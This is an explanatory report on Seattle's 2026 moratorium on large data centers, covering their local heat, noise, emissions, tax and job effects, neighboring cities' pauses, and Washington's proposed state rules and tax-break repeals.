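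In a dense city, homes may be closer to a data center's fans. Traffic covers some of the sound during the day, so the main concern is at night, when a steady hum stands out. Dry cooling may make this worse because it saves water by moving more air, which takes more or faster fans.

### Would South Seattle and Tukwila carry the burden?

At the committee hearings on 20 May, Rebecca Young told councilmembers that companies would probably put new data centers in South Seattle and Tukwila, and that these communities should not become "sacrifice zones". She was right about the likely locations. Sundberg reported that companies were still considering three of the April proposals in late May, two in SoDo, just north of South Seattle's residential neighborhoods, and one in Tukwila. The main exception to this pattern is Digital Realty's downtown project. Tukwila's 18 existing data centers are close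 to homes.

Data centers need large buildings and heavy electrical equipment, so industrial land suits them. But the people near that land are already exposed to more pollution and heat than other residents of the region, so they are less able to tolerate even a modest increase.

South Seattle and Tukwila would get the generator exhaust, noise and waste heat. Everyone on the system shares the water supply and electricity bills, while pollution from extra power generation would mostly affect people near gas plants elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured what the 18 Tukwila data centers contribute to the air, noise or temperature around them. The city could learn more from a year of monitoring there than from any national estimate, but it would need Tukwila's cooperation.

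### Do data centers create heat islands?

A speaker at the July hearing warned of heat islands, and the council's June ordinance also listed heat as a health risk. Neither cited a study, and no published research seems to have tested the claim in South Seattle or Tukwila.

Simple physics gives a rough answer. A 50 MW data center gives off 50 MW of heat, as much as 33,000 portable heaters of 1,500 watts each. The wind carries it away, and the warming depends on how much air the heat mixes with:

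temperature rise = heat released ÷ (mass of air passing per second × heat capacity of air).

In a light breeze of 3 meters per second, the building's heat would warm the passing air by about 1.4°C (2.5°F) if it mixed into a stream 200 meters wide and 50 meters high. Once the heat had spread through a stream a kilometer wide and 100 meters high, the warming would fall to about 0.14°C (0.25°F).

A large data center could noticeably warm the next block on a still evening, but it would hardly change the temperature of a whole neighborhood. Several close together would warm the area more, and the effect would be worst during a heat wave with almost no wind. Most of an urban heat island comes from dark roofs, pavement and a lack of trees, and SoDo and the Tukwila industrial park already have plenty of pavement. A data center that replaced a warehouse would add waste heat, and one that replaced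 a park would also remove shade.

The cooling method also affects how much a data center warms the nearby air. An evaporative tower releases much of the heat in water vapor, which warms the air less than the hot exhaust from a dry cooler. A city that pushes data centers toward dry cooling to save water can expect somewhat more local heat.

### Heating offices with the Westin Building

Pipes already carry waste heat from Digital Realty's data center in Seattle's Westin Building across the street to help warm Amazon's offices, GeekWire reported. Digital Realty set up this small district-energy system with Clise Properties, a Seattle landowner.

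With this arrangement, the data center has less heat to get rid of, and the offices need less energy for heating. If the offices would otherwise have burned gas, the system also cuts carbon emissions.

The Westin Building is unusually well placed to supply heat because large offices that need it are right next door. A data center among SoDo's warehouses would have fewer customers for its heat, since piping hot water over long distances loses heat and costs money. The site of Digital Realty's new project, 301 Virginia Street, looks more promising because it is near the Westin Building and belongs to Clise Properties. Data centers produce heat all year, but buildings need most of it in winter, when the heat-island problem hardly exists, so reuse would do little for neighbors during a heat wave.

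### Can a data center on hydropower still raise emissions?

A data center in Seattle would not be nearly emissions-free, even though City Light's electricity is mostly hydropower, because the amount of water in the rivers limits how much the dams can produce.

When a new data center connects, City Light has to buy more power or sell less of its surplus to other utilities. Either way, another generator in the West has to make up the difference. Wind and solar farms usually already produce all they can, so that generator is often a gas plant. City Light's average emissions may barely change even though regional emissions rise.

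An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas supplied all the extra power, a 50 MW data center running at full capacity would add about 175,000 tons a year, about as much as 38,000 typical cars emit. This is close to a worst case, since at some hours the West has more solar or hydropower than it can use.

Drought makes the problem worse. Evan Sutton of Troublemakers told FOX 13 Seattle that "our hydropower is not as reliable as it once was". In a dry year, City Light has less power to sell and needs to buy more, as do other utilities that depend on the same rivers and snow.

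The mayor's statement included another national forecast, from the Center for Biological Diversity, that data centers' carbon emissions would triple by 2035 and use up 44% of what the power sector could emit under the US climate target. The forecast assumes that gas and coal will mainly fuel the expansion, which doesn't match City Light's own supply but comes closer to describing the plants that might cover a shortfall in that supply.

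### What does Washington's clean electricity law require?

Washington's Clean Energy Transformation Act of 2019 requires the electricity supply to be carbon-neutral by 2030 and 100% renewable or zero-carbon by 2045. Until 2045, utilities can meet up to a fifth of their obligation in other ways, such as buying renewable energy credits. They also show compliance over several years at a time. A data center could therefore run partly on gas power on a January night while City Light still complied with the law.

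Washington also has a cap-and-invest law, which sets a declining limit on greenhouse gas emissions and requires major polluters to hold an allowance for each ton they emit. It covers power plants in the state and electricity that utilities import. If City Light bought gas power for a data center, other polluters under the cap would in principle have to emit less, so total emissions under the cap would stay the same.

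Washington's cap doesn't cover some emissions that Seattle's power use could cause in other states. For example, if City Light stopped selling surplus hydropower to a utility in Idaho, that utility might burn more gas to serve its own customers. Washington also gives electric utilities free allowances based on forecasts that include data center demand, according to the Data Center Workgroup's findings. This doesn't raise the cap, but it weakens the price incentive to cut emissions and leaves fewer allowances for everyone else.

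In the long run, the effect on the climate depends on how quickly utilities can add clean power. Regional planners expect data centers and chip factories to add about 2,200 average megawatts of demand in the Northwest by 2030, or 4,800 in a high-growth case. In draft findings published by the Washington Department of Revenue (2025), a workgroup compared this to adding two cities the size of Seattle, or about five in the high case. The workgroup found that slow permitting, scarce equipment and a shortage of transmission lines already make it hard to keep up with demand, and that any substantial new use of electricity makes it harder for the state to decarbonize.

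This is why some residents asked for data centers to pay for new renewable power. If the rule only required a company to buy enough solar power to match its yearly electricity use, the company would still depend on other generators at night and through most of a Seattle winter. Requiring it to match its use hour by hour, with wind, batteries and some pauses in computing, would cost more but prevent most of the extra gas burning. Even then, the new wind and solar farms would serve the data center instead of replacing gas plants that already run.

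## What would Seattle lose by keeping large data centers out?

Seattle would lose some tax revenue, some construction work and probably a few hundred permanent jobs. Those losses are small for a city of nearly 800,000 people, and much smaller than the moratorium's critics suggest. The critics rely heavily on the example of a farm town where data centers pay most of the property tax, and on a study whose authors have since revised its most impressive results.

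### The case against the moratorium

The Seattle Times' August opinion piece makes the fullest case that the city would lose by keeping large data centers out. The University of Washington's political science department reposted it, possibly because someone there helped write it, but the repost has no byline.

According to the piece, the council's worries were legitimate, but each has its own remedy. Electricity rates can make data centers pay their full cost, and the city can set standards for water use, noise and location. On this view, a moratorium solves none of these problems and gives up jobs and tax revenue that would have grown over time.

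That argument was stronger in August than it would have been in April, because City Light's new terms for large data centers took effect in July. Those terms protect other customers from most of the cost whether or not the moratorium continues. Seattle may have little reason to turn away a data center that pays those rates, uses little water and keeps its fans and generators quiet.

Joe Nguyen, who heads the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, told Axios (2026) in May that the city's data center policies risked being "more symbolic than they are functional." He said that companies could build elsewhere, so the region would use just as much energy, and that people could see the restrictions as another attack on the technology industry. In *A Data Center Moratorium Won't Solve the Problems Proponents Say It Will*, Donald Kimball of the Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank,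 also expects developers to go elsewhere, but the piece is about the loss of a state tax break and a proposed national moratorium.

Nguyen is probably right about energy. If a project moved from Seattle to Quincy, in central Washington, it would still add to demand on the Northwest's grid. If it moved to a region that burns a lot of coal, its emissions would probably be higher than in Seattle.

But if the data centers do get built elsewhere, some of the opinion piece's other arguments no longer hold. The piece warns that the moratorium weakens demand for new kinds of long-duration batteries, which could also help wind and solar power, but a data center in Oregon can buy the same batteries. The piece also praises data center companies for bringing fiber-optic cable to rural areas, such as the 165-mile route Meta built across Indiana. Rural areas would get more of that cable if Seattle sent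 data centers their way.

Another critic thinks Seattle has little to lose because land and power cost so much in the city that large data centers there "simply aren't competitive," according to Platformonomics' *You Can’t Blame Data Centers in Seattle for Our Skyrocketing Electricity Prices* (2026). If so, the moratorium is pointless but does little harm. But the two large projects that entered the permit process before the deadline suggest that at least some companies are willing to pay Seattle's prices.

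### What happened to the Brookings study?

The Seattle Times piece cites an analysis of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. The analysis, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* by the economists Bahar and Wright (2026), reports that private employment rose by 4–5% over five to six years and wages by 3–4%. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has summarized the work.

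Such a study is difficult because companies choose where to build. Counties that attracted data centers were already growing faster than others, so a simple comparison would overstate how much growth the data centers caused.

In the May version of the paper, the economists dealt with this by building a "synthetic control" for each county. This was a weighted mix of counties without large data centers, chosen so that its employment had followed the same path as the real county's before the data center opened. They treated any gap afterwards as the data center's effect.

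After six years, the gap for the median county was about 4,400 private-sector jobs, including 700 in construction and 500 in the information sector, which covers data processing and telecommunications. That is far more than the 50 to 200 operations staff a data center typically employs, though about half the counties later got more data centers.

Bahar and Wright have since changed the comparison in *New evidence on data center employment effects*. They compare places where companies built about 1,500 data centers with places where companies canceled 52 announced projects. This is a better test in one important way, because the places with canceled projects had also looked attractive to a data center company. It isn't perfect, since companies may have canceled some projects because the local economy was getting worse.

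| | May 2026 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Total private employment | Up 4–5% | No figure in the summary |
| Jobs in a typical county | About 4,400, of which 500 in information | About 100–200 |
| Wages | Up about 3% | Unchanged |
| Home prices | No statistically significant change | Up 2–5% |

Comparing 4,400 jobs with 100–200 exaggerates the change, because the newer figure appears to count only data processing and telecommunications. It is fairer to compare it with the 500 information jobs. Even so, the revision removes the opinion piece's evidence for higher wages and for a large rise in total employment. The revised summary has no date, so the figures in the opinion piece may have been current when it was published.

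In a magazine summary of the earlier results, Bahar and Wright had already called the 22% rise in information jobs the least settled of their findings. The May paper also mentioned a 2024 study of Texas counties that found no measurable effect on total employment.

### Do the results apply to a city like Seattle?

The percentages don't apply to King County, which has more than a million private-sector jobs. A county where 4,400 jobs is a 4–5% increase has about 100,000. Applying the same percentage to King County would mean that one large data center created over 40,000 jobs.

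The May study also left out counties where a large data center had opened before 2008, because their long-standing advantages made a fair comparison difficult. King County probably belongs in that group, since Tukwila already had data centers by then.

Bahar and Wright found that telecommunications employment grew in counties with hyperscale data centers, which need more fiber connections and network operations centers, but not in counties with colocation data centers, whose tenants may have no other local operations. They cite Equinix, one of the two companies still considering Seattle-area sites in May, as an example of a colocation company. Seattle might therefore have got the kind of data center that does less for local employment.

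*The economic impact of data centers*, a Georgia Tech study by Yue and Zeng, gives more reason to expect that Seattle would benefit from them. It found that employment rises by about 3.5% and wages by 5% in a county where a data center opens, and that metropolitan areas get most of the benefit. A big city has electricians, suppliers and network engineers who can take the work, whereas a rural county may have to bring them in.

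The 3.5% figure is close to the result that Bahar and Wright replaced after they changed their comparison, so part of it may also reflect growth that was already under way. And the "metropolitan" category includes many places much smaller than Seattle.

Excluding large data centers is unlikely to drive away Seattle's cloud computing jobs, because the engineers who design and manage cloud computing have worked in the area for two decades while most of the machines were elsewhere. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, are based in the region, but neither company runs a data center in the city. Councilmember Bob Kettle pointed out before the June vote that Amazon's are concentrated in Oregon and Microsoft's Washington sites are in Quincy, GeekWire reported. Nguyen's concern about the city's reputation with technology companies is harder to test.

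### What did data centers do for Quincy?

Quincy is a farming town of about 8,500 people, roughly 120 miles east of Seattle. Companies have been building data centers there for about 20 years because of cheap hydropower from the Columbia River. *Data Centers Can Fund a City's Future* (Tuohey, 2026) says the town now has roughly 30, while *Washington state grapples with the AI data center boom* (Giordano, 2026) says it has 56. Giordano may be counting buildings on the same campus separately.

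Data centers have greatly expanded Grant County's tax base. The Seattle Times piece says that the taxes paid by the county's ten largest taxpayers have risen by nearly 1,300% since the first data centers arrived, to $54 million in 2025. Seven of the ten are data centers, six of them in Quincy. Tuohey, who writes for a group that advises cities on economic policy, puts the data centers' share of Quincy's property taxes at 57%. Alex Ybarra, a Republican state legislator who grew up there, puts it at about 75%, as quoted in Federal Way Mirror's *Are data centers good or bad?* (2026). The two may be counting different taxes or different years.

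Quincy residents can see the results, which include a new $120 million high school, a hospital and a library. Fifteen years ago, the city's police department had one patrol officer on duty at a time, who had to call another department or an off-duty colleague for help, according to The Daily Herald's *Data centers*.

Property tax rates in Quincy also fell by about 70% over the past decade. Bills fell by less where property values rose, because a bill is the rate multiplied by the property's value. The bill on a home that doubled in value, for example, would have fallen by 40%. Washington limits how fast local governments can raise their total property tax, so when a data center adds a lot of taxable value, much of the benefit can reach other owners as a lower rate. Jim Ruud, the assessor in neighboring Douglas County, told The Daily Herald that data centers paying a million dollars are "moving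 it off other people."

Data centers deserve less credit for the fall in poverty. Microsoft reports that Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2012 to 13.1% in 2023. Ybarra attributes a similar fall to data centers and their taxes. In an interview carried by KPQ, he said that many Hispanic residents who used to have farm work for only six months of the year now have year-round jobs in security and other support services at the data centers.

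That could plausibly explain part of the change. Microsoft employs about 400 people at its data centers in central Washington and expects to have nearly 700 employees and contractors by the end of 2026, plus 200 security contractors. In a town of 8,500, a drop of 16 percentage points is about 1,400 people, so several hundred steady jobs could make a big difference if poor families got them.

But poverty was still near 30% in 2012, about seven years after construction began. Starting the comparison in 2012 also makes the result look better, because the country was still recovering from a deep recession. The national poverty rate fell from 15% to about 11% over the same years, and Washington's minimum wage rose from $9.04 to $15.74 an hour, much faster than inflation. In a farm town, that raise alone could have lifted many families out of poverty. Nobody appears to have measured the effects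 of these causes separately.

Former Quincy mayor Patty Martin has campaigned against the town's data centers since they first arrived, according to OPB's *A small town in Central Washington is Microsoft’s answer* (2026). Quincy depends so heavily on this one industry that a change in how the state taxes computers could damage its budget. Seattle does not face the same risk.

### How much tax would a data center pay in Seattle?

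The $54 million that Grant County's largest taxpayers pay comes to about $540 for each of the county's roughly 100,000 residents. The same amount would come to $69 for each Seattle resident.

A rough estimate for a single building gives a similar impression. Bahar and Wright put the cost of a typical hyperscale campus at $500 million to $2 billion. If a 100 MW data center in Seattle had a taxable value of $1 billion, it would account for $9.5 million a year in property tax at a rate of about 0.95%, which is close to recent Seattle rates. Taxes on its electricity would add about $8 million, using the ordinary rates in the earlier 100 MW example.

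That comes to $17.5 million a year, or about $22 per resident. Some of it would go to the state, the county and the schools, but even if the city kept it all, the money would be less than 1% of its general fund of around $2 billion.

The total could be much larger. A building full of the newest AI chips might be worth several billion dollars, though the taxable value of computers falls quickly as they age. Sales tax could also add a large sum at the start. At a little over 10%, the tax on $500 million of servers would be more than $50 million, most of it for the state, unless a state tax break applied.

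Sundberg reported a far bigger figure from Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's national lobbying group. Levi claimed that data centers generated $1.8 billion in state and local taxes in Washington in 2023. He used the figure to argue against a bill that repealed some state tax incentives, not against Seattle's moratorium.

Property taxes alone can't easily explain the $1.8 billion. Grant County has the state's best-known group of data centers, and the $54 million from its ten largest taxpayers is 3% of that total. Sales, business and electricity taxes must add a good deal, but the total probably also includes taxes paid by suppliers and by workers spending their wages, which industry studies often count. Many of those people would have other jobs without the data centers, so the state wouldn't lose all of that revenue.

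Even if Levi's figure is right, it describes data centers that already operate across Washington. Seattle's moratorium doesn't close any of them.

### How many people would work there?

In May, Neil Patel of the Georgetown Business Association complained that data centers take up land that could provide jobs. He also told councilmembers, "Data centers do not actually create jobs."

His statement was wrong if taken literally. About 250 people work at Sabey's Quincy site, including its customers' employees, according to the Columbia Basin Herald (2026). Giordano reported that the campus is capped at 70 MW, so it has about 3.6 jobs per megawatt. The hyperscale campuses in Bahar and Wright's paper typically draw 100 to 500 MW and employ 50 to 200 people. If the larger campuses have larger staffs, these campuses provide only 0.4 to 0.5 jobs per megawatt.

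For example, a 50 MW data center could occupy 4.6 acres of land, the size of the SoDo site where a developer has proposed a large data center.

| Staffing | Jobs per MW | Jobs at 50 MW | Jobs per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hyperscale campus | 0.4–0.5 | 20–25 | 4–5 |
| Sabey's Quincy campus | 3.6 | about 180 | about 39 |

SoDo is part of an industrial area with very roughly 60,000 jobs on 5,000 acres, including streets and rail yards, or 12 jobs per acre. A hyperscale building would employ far fewer people per acre than that average, as Patel feared. A colocation building staffed like Sabey's could employ more, partly because it would have several floors. Sabey's figure of 39 is probably at the high end, because it may include people who visit regularly but don't work there full time.

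Construction would temporarily employ more people than operations. Meta's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak, compared with just over 300 permanent operations jobs. In Quincy, construction jobs have lasted because companies have kept building since 2005, but Seattle has too little industrial land to expect the same.

Digital Realty's mixed-use proposal downtown shows that some sites can accommodate both computers and people. Permanent rules could require similar projects where land is scarce. Councilmember Eddie Lin doubts that the city is the right place for larger data centers, according to Giordano.

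### Would AI be slower in Seattle?

The Seattle Times piece argues that "distance is delay", so a clinic's diagnostic assistant or a classroom tutor will perform worse if the nearest data center is far away. It warns that the city's poorest residents will feel this most.

Distance does cause delay, but very little of it. Light travels through optical fiber at about 124 miles per millisecond (a thousandth of a second), so

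minimum round-trip delay in milliseconds = 2 × distance in miles ÷ 124.

Real connections take longer because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds some delay. The last column gives rough estimates for an ordinary good connection.

| From Seattle to | Distance | Minimum round trip | Likely round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quincy | 120 miles | 2 ms | 4–8 ms |
| Eastern Oregon | 175 miles | 3 ms | 6–12 ms |
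| Spokane | 230 miles | 4 ms | 6–12 ms |
| Northern Virginia | 2,300 miles | 37 ms | 60–80 ms |

An AI chatbot commonly takes several hundred milliseconds to start answering and several seconds to finish. Moving its computers from SoDo to Quincy would add less than a hundredth of a second, too little for a student or nurse to notice. The chatbot streams its answer, so the user waits for the extra distance only once, not for every word.

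A few uses, such as some kinds of industrial control and financial trading, need very short delays. In live conversation with an AI, the delay from using a data center in Virginia might be just noticeable, but Seattle has closer options. Platformonomics reports that the city government's own data center is in Spokane.

The moratorium also leaves in place the local data centers that hospitals, emergency services and universities already use, so a customer that needs its computers nearby can probably keep them there.

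Keeping large data centers out of Seattle would probably contribute little to any shortage of computing power, which could slow AI services or make them more expensive wherever the user lives. The five April proposals totaled 369 MW, less than 2% of the about 20,000 MW that US data centers used on average in 2023, and companies can build most of that capacity elsewhere.

### Could the city have studied data centers without a pause?

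The Seattle City Council described the moratorium as a temporary freeze while the city conducts "comprehensive impact studies." The Seattle Times piece argues that the city could do the studies without halting applications. That is true, since City Light and the other departments can do research while permit applications are pending.

Without the moratorium, a company that filed a complete application during the study could have locked in the old land use rules and avoided any new ones the study produced. The two large projects that Krieg described entered the permit process just before the moratorium began, and more companies could have done the same with another year to apply.

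The opinion piece has a good point about electricity, though. Developers can't lock in electricity rates by filing a building application, and City Light wrote its new terms in a few months, so the city never needed the pause to make data centers pay for their power. The pause is more useful for rules on the location, size and design of data centers.

The council also had a middle option, because the state law that allows moratoriums also allows temporary zoning controls. Seattle could have accepted applications under strict interim limits on size, noise and cooling, and developers who filed early would have locked in those limits instead of the old rules. But the city would have had to choose the limits before doing the studies. If it made them too loose, it would have been stuck with the resulting buildings for decades.

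Seattle loses much less by waiting a year than by keeping large data centers out permanently. The companies behind the April proposals had only preliminary designs, and large data centers would have needed years of grid work and construction anyway. The loss would grow if the council kept renewing the pause without settling its permanent rules, because companies can't plan around a deadline that keeps changing.

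The council gave its critics some reason to doubt that study was its only aim. When it announced the June vote, it also wrote that the legislation would "help prevent the siting of large data centers in Seattle."

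## Can Seattle's rules work if its neighbors and the state choose differently?

Seattle can decide what companies build inside the city and what City Light charges them, but a company can avoid both by building a few miles away. Burien and Federal Way have also paused data centers. Tukwila, which has at least 18 data centers, had not adopted a pause by mid-July. State lawmakers won't take up statewide rules until January 2027.

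A speaker at the July hearing worried about new data centers "in South Seattle at Tukwila." Seattle's moratorium does not apply in Tukwila. City Light's higher rates do apply in the part of Tukwila that the utility serves, but they would affect no more than five data centers there, the South Seattle Emerald reported. Puget Sound Energy, a private utility, serves other parts of Tukwila and much of the surrounding county. A large data center in those areas would not be subject to Seattle's zoning or its electricity rates.

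Tukwila also allows data centers as a permitted use in seven commercial and industrial districts, according to the city's short handout *Data Center Regulations*. The city's definition covers secure, climate-controlled buildings with backup power and network equipment. It sets no limit on electrical capacity, so a 50 MW data center falls under the same definition as a 2 MW one in those districts.

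The handout lists existing data centers at only three addresses, but the Emerald, using an online map, found 18 in a single industrial park. The city is probably counting sites, while the map shows each facility separately.

### What the neighboring governments have done

The table draws mainly on *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's cities and counties.

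| Government | Action in 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tukwila | No legislation as of 14 July | Allows data centers in seven zoning districts |
| Burien | Emergency moratorium, apparently in place by 8 July | One year, on building and land development permits for data centers |
| Renton | Council vote on 1 June to start work on a moratorium; probably adopted since | Length unclear; existing code limits data centers to 200,000 square feet |
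| Federal Way | Emergency moratorium, 7 July | One year, on new and expanded data centers |
| King County | Apparently none | County zoning covers only land outside the cities |

MRSC offers its list as a set of examples, so Tukwila or King County could have acted since without appearing on it.

Renton's status is the least clear. *Renton City Council sets AI data center moratorium in motion* (Dotson, 2026) reported that the council voted unanimously to refer the idea of a moratorium to city staff, eight days before Seattle's vote. A later MRSC article, *What the Data Center Boom Means for Washington Local Governments*, includes Renton among the cities that have adopted data center moratoriums, but MRSC's list of ordinances doesn't. Renton also has a moratorium on battery storage, and MRSC may have confused the two.

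*How Can Local Governments Prepare for Data Centers?* (Bauer, 2026) describes Renton's limit of 200,000 square feet. That limit would not keep out the kind of building Seattle has paused. A developer in Cle Elum, a small town in the mountains east of Seattle, wants to fit 20 MW into 100,000 square feet. At that density, the largest building Renton allows could use 40 MW, about twice Seattle's threshold.

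Burien, like Seattle, seems to have passed its moratorium before holding a hearing. On 10 July, The B-Town Blog's *Burien data center moratorium* still called the measure "proposed" ahead of a hearing on the 13th, but another newspaper had already reported that Burien had passed it.

Federal Way acted before anyone had applied to build a data center there. Josie (2026), in *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers*, reported that residents were alarmed by a planned building of just over a million square feet on the site of the Wild Waves water park. The plans showed loading docks on two sides, which suggested an ordinary warehouse. Councilmembers said they had asked a man about putting a data center there, and he told them, "Absolutely not." The council adopted the moratorium anyway, partly because another owner might build three warehouses elsewhere in the city.

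Governments farther away have also restricted data centers. Skagit County, north of Seattle, had no formal proposals either when it adopted a six-month pause, according to KIRO 7's *Skagit County hits pause on building data centers to protect farmlands* (2026). Marysville and Snohomish County also chose six months, and Spokane chose a year. Tacoma passed no new law, but officials there interpreted the existing zoning code to mean that the city cannot permit stand-alone data centers, according to Connect CRE's *Stand-Alone Data Centers Banned in Tacoma*.

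Some of these pauses will expire soon. Snohomish County's six-month *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* (2026) took effect on 24 June and will expire around 24 December unless the county renews it. If it does expire, Seattle's moratorium will outlast it by more than five months, and developers could have more sites to choose from north of the city by January.

### Do restrictions push data centers elsewhere?

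People on both sides expect data centers to move when a city restricts them, but there is little direct evidence that Seattle's moratorium has caused any to move. None of the companies behind the five April proposals appears to have announced a new site in a neighboring city.

Sabey's proposal is a small piece of evidence against the idea that data center companies can easily escape Seattle's politics by building in Tukwila. Sabey was the company best placed to do so, and Seattle's moratorium could not have stopped its project there. But it withdrew the proposal and blamed the design, Government Technology reported.

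The Cle Elum project doesn't appear to have been displaced from Seattle, though it is within about 90 miles of the city and became news in August. The developer, Blue Fern Development, acquired the land in June 2025, ten months before the Seattle proposals became public, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Washington Officials Introduce Data Center Moratorium to Block 20MW Project*. At 20 MW, the data center would also be close to the size that Seattle still allows. Local officials introduced a moratorium to block it, so the developer hasn't found much refuge there.

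Most claims about displacement elsewhere in the country are general. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to local or state limits by targeting nearby states with weaker protections, but it offers this as a reason for federal action, not as a measured effect. Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026) reported in August that developers were finding ways to go ahead outside local jurisdictions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised clients in the spring to consider the regulatory climate when choosing sites and said that "contingency locations are a must."

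It is too early to tell whether the moratorium is pushing data centers to Seattle's neighbors, because the moratorium is six months old and a large data center takes years to plan and connect. The best early sign would be more applications to Tukwila, King County and Puget Sound Energy than in the year before the moratorium, but growing demand for AI everywhere could also cause that increase.

The need for electricity also makes a data center harder to move than a warehouse. A company that leaves SoDo for the part of Tukwila that City Light serves would face the same rates and wait for power. To avoid them, it would have to find another utility with tens of megawatts to spare. City Light's terms are therefore harder to avoid than the zoning rules, and a state law that applied similar terms to every utility would make them even harder to avoid.

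### What did House Bill 2515 require?

State legislators tried to pass such a law before the Seattle controversy began. House Bill 2515, sponsored by Representative Beth Doglio, would have required utilities to write rates or contracts that make large energy users pay the full cost of serving them. It also called for data centers to use less power when the grid is short, known as curtailment, and for public reports on sustainability. These terms resemble the ones City Light adopted in July.

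The bill failed in March. Sundberg reported that it did not get through the Senate after intense lobbying by Amazon, Microsoft and other large technology companies. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, argued that the rules could make Washington less competitive. News of five large data centers in Seattle came out in April, too late to help the bill's supporters.

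Members of the governor's Data Center Workgroup disagree about whether Washington needs such a law. According to MRSC, they broadly agreed that utility regulators and boards already have tools to protect other customers, but disagreed about whether those tools are sufficient. City Light's July terms show that a utility can protect its customers without waiting for the legislature. But the terms apply only in City Light's territory, and a company can look for a utility with weaker protections.

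### How much are the state's tax breaks worth?

In 2010, Washington began exempting data centers in rural counties from sales tax on servers, replacement equipment and the labor to install them. Legislators extended the exemption to King, Pierce and Snohomish counties in 2022. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* that data centers there saved $42.4 million over three years. That is about $14 million a year, a small part of the statewide savings.

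In 2026, Governor Bob Ferguson signed Senate Bill 6231, which repealed part of the sales tax exemption for data centers. Since 1 July, operators have had to pay sales tax when they replace or refurbish old servers (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). New data centers still don't pay sales tax on certain construction and equipment costs.

On 30 November, Ferguson announced that he would propose ending this last exemption in his 2027–29 budget. *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (Washington Governor's Office, 2026) projects that this would raise more than $25 million a year for the state.

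These estimates are hard to square with the total amount that data centers have been saving:

| Estimate | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue from the exemption repealed in 2026 | About $50 million (Sundberg) or $60 million (Robinson) |
| Revenue from ending the last exemption | More than $25 million |
| All data center exemptions in 2023, from the state workgroup | More than $118 million |
| Tax breaks reported in 2025, from Front and Centered | Almost $200 million |

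Front and Centered, an environmental justice organization, wants a statewide moratorium. The two repeals together would bring in roughly $75–85 million a year, less than half the total the organization found for 2025. Sundberg asked the governor's office about the difference and got no reply.

Local taxes could explain some of the gap. The state's own sales tax is 6.5%, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Steps toward a fairer tax system*, and cities and counties add their own. If the $200 million includes local taxes and the combined rate averages 10%, the state's share is

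$200 million × 6.5 ÷ 10 = $130 million.

That still leaves at least $45 million unexplained. The true gap would be larger, because most of the exempt equipment is probably in rural counties, where local rates are lower.

The rest might come from data centers that qualified for the exemption earlier and will keep it, or from unusually high purchases in 2025. The governor's forecast might also assume that companies will buy less in Washington once they have to pay the tax. None of the published figures is detailed enough to test these explanations, so the estimates can't be reconciled for now. Legislators should ask what explains the difference before they vote, because if data centers would keep more than $100 million a year in tax breaks, the proposal would not in practice end the "last" one.

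Opponents of the repeal are more worried about losing projects. The coalition's Khara Boender told Axios that the state could become much less attractive for projects that provide work for "tens of thousands of skilled trades people" (Santos, 2026, *Washington state sets its sights on data centers*). The state workgroup found that data centers accounted for 8,990 direct jobs in Washington in 2023, so Boender was probably including construction workers. Drew MacEwen, a Republican state senator, called the governor's plan "one more flashy neon sign" telling businesses they were not welcome.

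The concern about competition is reasonable. Oregon has no sales tax, and Amazon already has many data centers there, just across the Columbia River. Without the exemption, a company that bought $500 million of servers for a new data center in Washington would pay $32.5 million in state sales tax, and would pay again whenever it replaced them. Around 38 to 40 states offer some kind of tax break for data centers, according to Robinson. But a company choosing between Washington and Oregon also has to consider land, power and the wait for a grid connection. And a company that comes only for a tax break brings the state less revenue.

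### What would the governor's plan change in Seattle?

Ferguson said he wanted Washington to adopt the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country. Besides ending the tax break, he wants developers to pay for the power they use without raising costs for existing customers, meet strict water standards and contribute to the state's clean energy goals. Operators would have to disclose their water and energy use.

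He also wants to prohibit state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data center projects. Without its agreements, Seattle City Light could have told the city's elected leaders and the public about the five proposals much earlier.

Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt are sponsoring the legislation, but they haven't finished writing it. Doglio told Santos that it would go further than House Bill 2515, especially on reporting and transparency. Ferguson said of the legislation, "It's getting done this year," and added that data center operators were taking part in the discussions.

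Washington's cities can make their own land use rules only where these don't conflict with state law, so the effect on Seattle depends largely on whether the legislature treats the state rules as a minimum or a maximum. If they are a minimum, Seattle can keep stricter limits and Tukwila has to meet at least the state's. If the legislature forbids cities to go further, perhaps in exchange for the industry's support, Seattle could lose some of the rules it is now writing.

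Seattle's moratorium could expire about six weeks before a state law passed in 2027 takes effect. The moratorium ends on 10 or 11 June. The legislative session runs from 11 January to late April, and new laws in Washington normally take effect 90 days after a session ends, which would be in late July. Unless legislators include an emergency clause to make the law effective sooner, the city would need to have its permanent rules ready or renew the moratorium to avoid a gap.

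The state's rules could also apply to projects that Seattle's moratorium doesn't cover, such as Digital Realty's. Vesting protects such a project from new zoning, but not from changes in electricity prices or tax breaks.

### The campaign for a three-year statewide moratorium

More than 100 organizations want the state to temporarily stop all new data centers, according to *More regulation, end tax breaks* (Ford, 2026). They formed the WA Data Center Moratorium Coalition, which called the governor's proposals "long overdue" but said they fell far short of what it was asking for.

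Front and Centered is asking for a three-year moratorium and plans to work with legislators on a bill for the 2027 session. It surveyed 30 communities that it considers the most affected by data centers and concluded that they don't have enough energy or water to spare for very large data centers. The group's Jamie Hearn told KIRO 7 that air pollution, water scarcity and other harms "come together and compound" in places that are already struggling (*Washington groups seek three-year moratorium on new data centers*, 2026). That argument applies better to the dry farmland of central Washington than to Seattle, where a large data center would use less than 1% of the water supply.

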